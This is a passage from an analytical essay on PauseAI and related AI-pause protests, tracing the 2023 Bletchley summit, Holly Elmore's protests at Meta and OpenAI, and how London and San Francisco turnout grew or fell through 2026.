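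PauseAI broadly accepted the summit's subject but wanted a much stronger conclusion. The letter's signatories objected to the subject because they thought risks such as extinction were getting too much attention. The two campaigns' demands also addressed different problems, since a pause on training larger models would not help people whom existing systems had treated unfairly, and giving trade unions seats would not by itself stop anyone from training a larger model. Both campaigns thought the companies had too much influence over the governments that were supposed to regulate them.

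Tegmark thought the quarrel was fading. He told Bloomberg that people worried about loss of control were realising they needed people worried about immediate harms as allies to get any safety standards at all. PauseAI's summit demands included nothing about existing harms that might have attracted such allies, although Stewart had talked about job losses and disinformation before the October protest.

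Connected by Data found another way to show what the public thought. It recruited 11 members of the public, chosen to be representative, to follow the discussions at a series of fringe events, and they made seven recommendations. Eleven people are a tiny sample, but a politician could learn more about ordinary voters from them than from protesters who had chosen to come.

### Billboards, a poll and advertisements for delegates

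Two other groups had roughly the same aims as PauseAI. The Campaign for AI Safety put up a few billboards in London asking for a pause on scaling, and promoted a British petition for a worldwide moratorium, which had 48 signatures. It told its supporters that Control AI was running a larger campaign in the city.

Control AI's YouGov poll of 18 and 19 October showed much more support than the 48 signatures did, though agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (Control AI, 2023) reports that 78 percent of British voters supported a global watchdog for AI, 86 percent supported a ban on deepfakes, and a majority wanted to prevent superintelligence. Support did not divide along party lines, which was some reassurance for those who feared that protest would make AI safety a partisan issue.

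Control AI had formed that October to stop the summit from endorsing "responsible scaling policies". Under such a policy, a company continues to train larger models but commits to particular safety measures when the models reach certain levels of risk. In its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the group took credit for the lack of any such endorsement in the summit's communiqué. The communiqué contains nothing about scaling, but Control AI offers no evidence that its campaign caused the omission. Participants in the roundtable that Donelan chaired did credit the companies with "significant progress" on these policies, while asking them to improve the policies within months.

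To reach the delegates directly, The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation, began showing online advertisements to people in and around Bletchley Park early on the Thursday. According to The Citizens' *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads*, the advertisements used AI-generated images to accuse Sunak of letting technology platforms control him. The group wanted to show delegates the kind of manipulated image that already worried it. Like the signatories of the open letter, it thought the serious risks were already here. The advertisements could reach delegates inside the fence, but there is no record of how many saw one.

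### What the governments agreed

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. It gives the developers of such models a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The signatories also resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to them, which could differ from country to country. The declaration does not include a pause, a limit on training or any binding obligation. Its signatories also noted the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, which was not the priority PauseAI had asked for.

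On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and a group of leading AI companies backed a plan for governments to help test new models before release. China did not join, and Rappler reported that the Chinese delegation was absent that day. Perrigo found that the plan lacked detail. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised in June to give Britain early access to their models, and Sunak did not explain what was new or whether governments would get the models themselves or only be able to query them. The summit's other practical results were Britain's AI Safety Institute, which would carry out such tests, and an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio.

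Participants left some stronger ideas for later summits, including that governments might presume a model to be dangerous until its developer proves it safe, and that they might test models early in training. These resemble PauseAI's demand for controls that apply before training starts, but the presumption of danger would only have held up a model's release. In DW's *AI* (2023), the German broadcaster's report on the summit, Bengio, whom the governments chose to lead their scientific report, argued that companies should have to demonstrate safety before they may build a model at all. His position was close to that of the protesters, but the governments did not adopt it.

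In May 2024, Meindertsma concluded that the summit had led to no meaningful regulation. Almost two years later, his group made the same complaint about Britain, saying there had been no new legislation and "not even a consultation" (PauseAI, 2026).

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the summit. In *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, published by the Blavatnik School of Government, he conceded that the agreements were thin but argued that the alternative was no summit, rather than a better one. He saw it as a conference, which was never going to produce binding law. He credited it with bringing China into the discussion and creating a group of officials and experts who would meet again in South Korea and France. He also wrote that deadlines matter to bureaucracies and that they now had some to meet.

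Martin would not have wanted PauseAI's version of success either. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while neglecting the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data every day. He feared that talk of extinction would divert effort in the same way. His analogy is a useful warning about attention, but it doesn't show that the danger from AI is equally remote. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* suggested that Sunak could count it as a win that prime-time news had covered driverless cars and possible cancer cures rather than human obsolescence, though for the protesters such coverage was close to a failure.

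Meindertsma and Martin don't really contradict each other about what happened in November 2023. Martin's case rested on the meetings that would follow, and the record of those meetings supports him less well. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* called the later French summit a setback for managing AI risk. In a statement addressed to Britain's technology secretary, PauseAI quotes Miller, the director of its British group, as saying that the country that hosted the Bletchley summit should lead the way to an international pause.

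## What the organisers learned, and how later protests compare

The day after the October protests, Elmore promised a written post-mortem, but she does not seem to have published one. The closest thing to one is an early 2024 podcast, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, in which she compared the San Francisco protest of 21 October with the one she had organised outside Meta's office three weeks earlier. She thought the Meta protest had probably been more successful, although it was the first she had run.

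### Twenty-five people outside Meta

Meta had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its Llama models. Anyone who downloads them can strip out the safety measures, and Meta cannot take the copies back. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) announced a protest for 29 September and asked the company to stop releasing weights, take AI risks seriously and accept responsibility for harm its models cause. She chose 4 p.m. on a Friday so that protesters could talk to employees on their way home. One reader warned that when people protested outside his former workplace, managers suggested leaving by a side door, and he did.

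The demand was narrower than a pause and appealed to some people who didn't want a pause. Matthew Barnett planned to come even though he was "vaguely against" stopping AI development. He did not think the existing Llama models were dangerous, but he expected Meta to eventually release one that terrorists could use, and he thought a single biological attack would probably outweigh all the benefits of open models. Another reader thought Meta was the wrong target because three other companies were ahead of it and racing harder.

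The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to Elmore's description of Meta's models as "fundamentally unsafe", saying that the current ones were nowhere near the level of danger that worried most people in AI safety. He feared that campaigners would enter later debates about extinction with five or ten years of false alarms behind them. Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, doubted that the public notices such distinctions. Johnston's campaigns had won detailed policies with much vaguer protests, and precision had mattered later, in talks with companies and legislators. Johnston was thinking of passers-by, who will not remember the exact wording, while Ngo was thinking of hostile experts, who might.

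Elmore defended the word "unsafe" but dropped her accusation that Meta falsely described its models as open source. Readers noticed that Meta could have answered this by opening the models further, the opposite of what she wanted. She conceded that the point was "maybe too subtle for a protest".

Only 25 people came to the Meta protest, fewer than in October, but journalists were so interested that Elmore could barely keep up. She suspected that many of them already had criticisms of Meta and that the protest gave them an occasion to voice them. She prepared for the same level of press interest in October, but it didn't come.

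Elmore told The Inside View that novelty might explain the difference, since the Meta protest was the first of its kind. The conflict at Meta was also easier to understand, because reporters saw a company and some people who wanted it to stop. She thought the October protest might have been "too tenuous", since it involved a group in a California park acting in solidarity with groups elsewhere over a meeting in England. She admitted she had not worked out what interests the media.

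Partly for this reason, she chose OpenAI's San Francisco office for her next protest, on 12 February 2024. It seems to have had more press coverage than the October protests, even though an AI safety protest at a company was no longer new. This suggests that a visible opponent mattered more than novelty, though the protest was also tied to a recent news story.

### The Pentagon message

In January 2024, OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy and was taking on the Pentagon as a client. Elmore had already planned a general protest, and she added a demand that OpenAI end the relationship. In her press release, she mistakenly wrote that OpenAI had changed its charter, which sets out its mission. It had changed only its rules for users of its services. She corrected the mistake wherever she could find it, added correction notes, and told the protesters'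 group chat.

One attendee thought the correction missed the main problem. OpenAI's announced work for the Pentagon was on open-source cybersecurity, and OpenAI and the Pentagon were also discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. OpenAI still prohibited the use of its services to develop weapons. The protest announcement mentioned none of this, so the attendee thought an ordinary reader would imagine weapons. The attendee's housemate lost interest in the protest after hearing the details, while three or four pro-Palestinian activists came because of the announcement. The attendee originally called the messaging deceptive and asked effective altruists to find a way to prevent such messaging.

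Elmore denied intending to mislead anyone. She said she had confused two words, was horrified when she noticed, and spent hours correcting the mistake. She had not expected people to assume that the work involved combat, and later accepted that she had been too immersed in the subject to read her own text as a stranger would. She refused to give effective altruists any say over PauseAI US, which she said was not part of their movement.

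The attendee was right about the omission. Before the protest, a caller on The Inside View had mentioned the cybersecurity work to Elmore, and the podcast's host had told her he felt uneasy about accusing OpenAI without knowing the details. She answered that companies deliberately keep protesters from knowing such things. That justifies acting before everything is certain, but it doesn't justify leaving out what is already public. Still, carelessness explains the episode well enough without any intent to deceive.

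Even before the dispute, Elmore had concluded that she relied too much on news hooks and long briefing documents. She wanted protests that people could join without studying anything, where they would bring their own signs and go for drinks afterwards. Such protests make factual mistakes less likely but give reporters less to write about.

She also said she had reached "a plateau in numbers" and was considering protests that would not need a crowd. A few people, or even one, could stand outside OpenAI day after day to make working there less prestigious. The host doubted this would work, noting that OpenAI's employees had rallied behind Altman during the boardroom crisis of November 2023, amid worldwide attention. He thought protesters might only make them angrier.

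### From twenty people to a thousand

Elmore's long-term response to the plateau was to be patient. Some people had told her that a poorly attended protest looks weak and ends a campaign before it starts. She thought this was clearly wrong, because everything she had organised had started small and grown.

PauseAI first grew by spreading to more countries. On 13 May 2024, a week before the second AI summit, its supporters protested in thirteen countries, according to TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024). That was about twice as many countries as Elmore had announced for October 2023, but only about 20 people protested in London, outside the science and technology ministry. PauseAI's protest at Google DeepMind in June 2025 drew a few dozen people.

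The first large increase in turnout came on 28 February 2026, when PauseAI marched with a new group called Pull the Plug and several others past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion session after the march.

PauseAI received much more publicity in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could cause human extinction, and newspapers reported that AI agents had hacked companies. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days. PauseAI UK protested at Downing Street on 15 September, but Foot did not give the turnout.

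The largest protest on record up to early December was PauseAI UK's march from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, put the turnout at about 1,000 people, most of them young. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gives only "hundreds". The marchers wanted an international treaty to halt the training of the most advanced models, and one compared it to the worldwide ban on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

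On 5 December, hundreds more took the same route in a march that Pull the Plug organised with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026). Several hundred people joined a PauseAI Sweden demonstration in Stockholm the same day, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), which relied on the news service Omni.

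Turnout in San Francisco, by contrast, fell during 2026. About 200 people protested there on 21 March, but only about two dozen came to a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside the Dreamforce technology conference on 17 September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). About two dozen also attended a rally at OpenAI's office on 20 October (KQED, 2026, *‘Freeze AI Now’*).

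| Date | London | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2023 | – | 25 |
| 21 October 2023 | no count | 30 to 40 |
| 13 May 2024 | about 20 | – |
| June 2025 | a few dozen | – |
| 28 February 2026 | about 300 | – |
| 21 March 2026 | – | about 200 |
| 17 September 2026 | – | about 24 |
| 20 October 2026 | – | about 24 |
| 21 November 2026 | about 1,000, or "hundreds" | – |
| 5 December 2026 | "hundreds" | – |

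Elmore's prediction therefore came true in London but not, so far, in her own city, San Francisco. The comparison is a little unfair to San Francisco, because its two autumn rallies were on a Thursday and a Tuesday, while all the 2026 London protests in the table were on Saturdays.

Miller claimed that PauseAI's protests double in size every seven months. Starting from 300 people in February 2026, that rate gives about 700 by 21 November, which fits the reports reasonably well. It fits the earlier period badly. Starting from 20 people in May 2024, it gives about 75 by June 2025, but the British group's largest protest until then had fewer than 50. The crowd then grew at least sixfold in eight months, when that rate would have little more than doubled it. London's turnout seems to have jumped twice rather than grown steadily, once when PauseAI found partners and once when AI risk became front-page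 news.

Doubling every seven months would also be too slow for Miller's purposes. He imagined a million people marching in Westminster and forcing the prime minister to open negotiations on a pause. A LessWrong reader compared this with a forecast that AI would surpass the best human experts in February 2029. At that rate, a march of 300 people would grow to about 10,600 by then and would not reach a million until the end of 2032.

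Elmore had a better account of how growth might happen. Many people had advised her to wait for a "warning shot", an alarming event that would make campaigning easy. She told The Inside View that movements rarely arise spontaneously, and that someone must have a network ready when the event comes. PauseAI UK had one ready in September 2026. But even if the "tens of thousands" who signed up were only 20,000 people, at most one in twenty of them joined the 1,000-strong march in November. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026), a German article from that September, has a headline about why worry over AI brings so few people onto the street.

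The network could also come from outside PauseAI. The rally at OpenAI on 20 October was part of an American walkout organised by Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions had launched only in August. The group held rallies in 50 cities and campuses within about three months of its launch. Its founders could call on existing organisations, which supports Elmore's general point but makes it harder to say how much three years of small pause protests contributed.

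### Marching with other causes

PauseAI became more formally organised during these years. In February 2024 Elmore was still handling the media alone and had just decided that her first employee should check her writing. Two years later Transformer reported that a chief executive, an organising director and a British director were at the London march.

PauseAI also acquired partners, and its event page called that march the first by a coalition of AI activist groups. One partner, Pull the Plug, was only a few months old. Its founders were Frieda Lurken, who had helped to start Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. They want citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops, and such an assembly could decide against a pause. PauseAI wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly (PauseAI, 2026). It had demanded much the same of companies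 in October 2023, and now it made the demand outside their offices.

The marchers came for many reasons. Three makers of picture books thought AI companies were stealing their work, and one of them had spent six hours making a flag to protest this. Others worried about the water that data centres use. A lecturer who had won a class action against Apple gave a speech that hardly mentioned AI. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but still named extinction as his main concern.

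The people Transformer's reporter asked at the later protest had not been following that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, though the reporter had expected everyone to be talking about it. In October 2023, by contrast, one attendee already knew most of the San Francisco crowd. By the later protest, the organisers had finally reached strangers. They also got national press, and Miller lists coverage in MIT Technology Review, the Independent and the Wall Street Journal.

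Lurken said campaigners did not have to choose between present harms and future ones, but some people who worried about extinction disliked protesting alongside left-wing critics of technology companies. On LessWrong, somebody who had been to a first protest complained of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood and wondered how it had come about. A reader replied that it was inevitable, because the people who know how to protest are on the left. The reader recalled that the best speaker by far at a PauseAI protest at OpenAI in early 2024 was a woman who condemned AI companies for violence against Palestine. The reader thought her speech may not have made sense, but that nobody else there could match its passion. Another reader objected that some people on the left worry about extinction too.

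Johnston had defended such alliances in the online debate over the Meta protest. Johnston argued that a law requiring developers to meet a long list of conditions before releasing a model would gain time, even if some of the conditions came from people who cared about copyright. An opponent feared that campaigners would end up with rules against moderate harms and nothing against extinction.

The London coalition has been loose in practice. Pull the Plug kept the February march's name, "March Against the Machines", for its own march on 5 December, but Mills names only Extinction Rebellion as the other organiser. Pull the Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, covered misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres, but mentioned neither extinction nor a pause. PauseAI had held its own march two weeks before Pull the Plug's. The groups may have disagreed, or each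 may have wanted its own event. Either way, politicians in Downing Street received separate demands from two smaller crowds.

American groups offer some evidence in the other direction. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the climate group Sunrise Movement, a nurses' union and Women's March among its partners, alongside the more specialised Stop the AI Race. The placards at OpenAI were about water and the power of technology companies. Yet the common demand was a freeze on AI development, very close to what PauseAI had been asking for since 2023. The walkout also resembled the protests of 21 October 2023 in having many locations, small crowds and no published attendance total. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at one campus.

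The protesters changed their targets less than Elmore's experience at Meta might suggest. The Meta and OpenAI protests and the February 2026 march took place at company offices, but the largest march ended at Downing Street. A visible opponent is probably most useful to a small group that needs a reporter to grasp the story quickly. A thousand people in Whitehall are easier to notice, whatever they are asking for.

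### Effects too small to measure

Before the Meta protest, one reader asked whether anybody had read the studies of "radical flanks", extreme groups that make moderate ones look more acceptable. Elmore believed in a similar effect because of her years around animal campaigns. People used to tell her that her vegetarianism was fine as long as she wasn't like PETA, an animal rights group known for its stunts, and she thought PETA had shifted their views without their noticing. She kept PauseAI away from stunts and disruption but thought a more extreme group might be useful. Her evidence is anecdotal, and the people she describes might have become more tolerant of vegetarians without PETA.

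Transformer reported that Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found autonomous weapons more likely than any other issue it examined to make the public see AI as a threat. If that is right, Elmore's Pentagon message was well chosen as publicity, even if it described OpenAI's work badly. But the finding does not show whether a protest is a good way to deliver that message.

Evidence from mass marches would not transfer easily to the protests of 2023 either, since a group of thirty acquaintances in a park does not represent the electorate and rarely gets onto the evening news. Any direct effect on opinion would also be too small to detect. San Francisco has roughly 800,000 inhabitants. If all of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who may have noticed the October protest had lived there and changed their minds, support for a pause in the city would have risen by less than half a percentage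 point, well within the margin of error of about three points in an ordinary poll of 1,000 people.

A small protest is more likely to matter through press coverage or the few people it recruits. Miller, for example, was the only person who joined Stewart at the first British protest, which Stewart organised outside Google DeepMind in May 2023. By November 2026 Miller was the director of the group that brought roughly a thousand people to Downing Street. One case, picked with hindsight, cannot show how often a two-person protest has a lasting effect.
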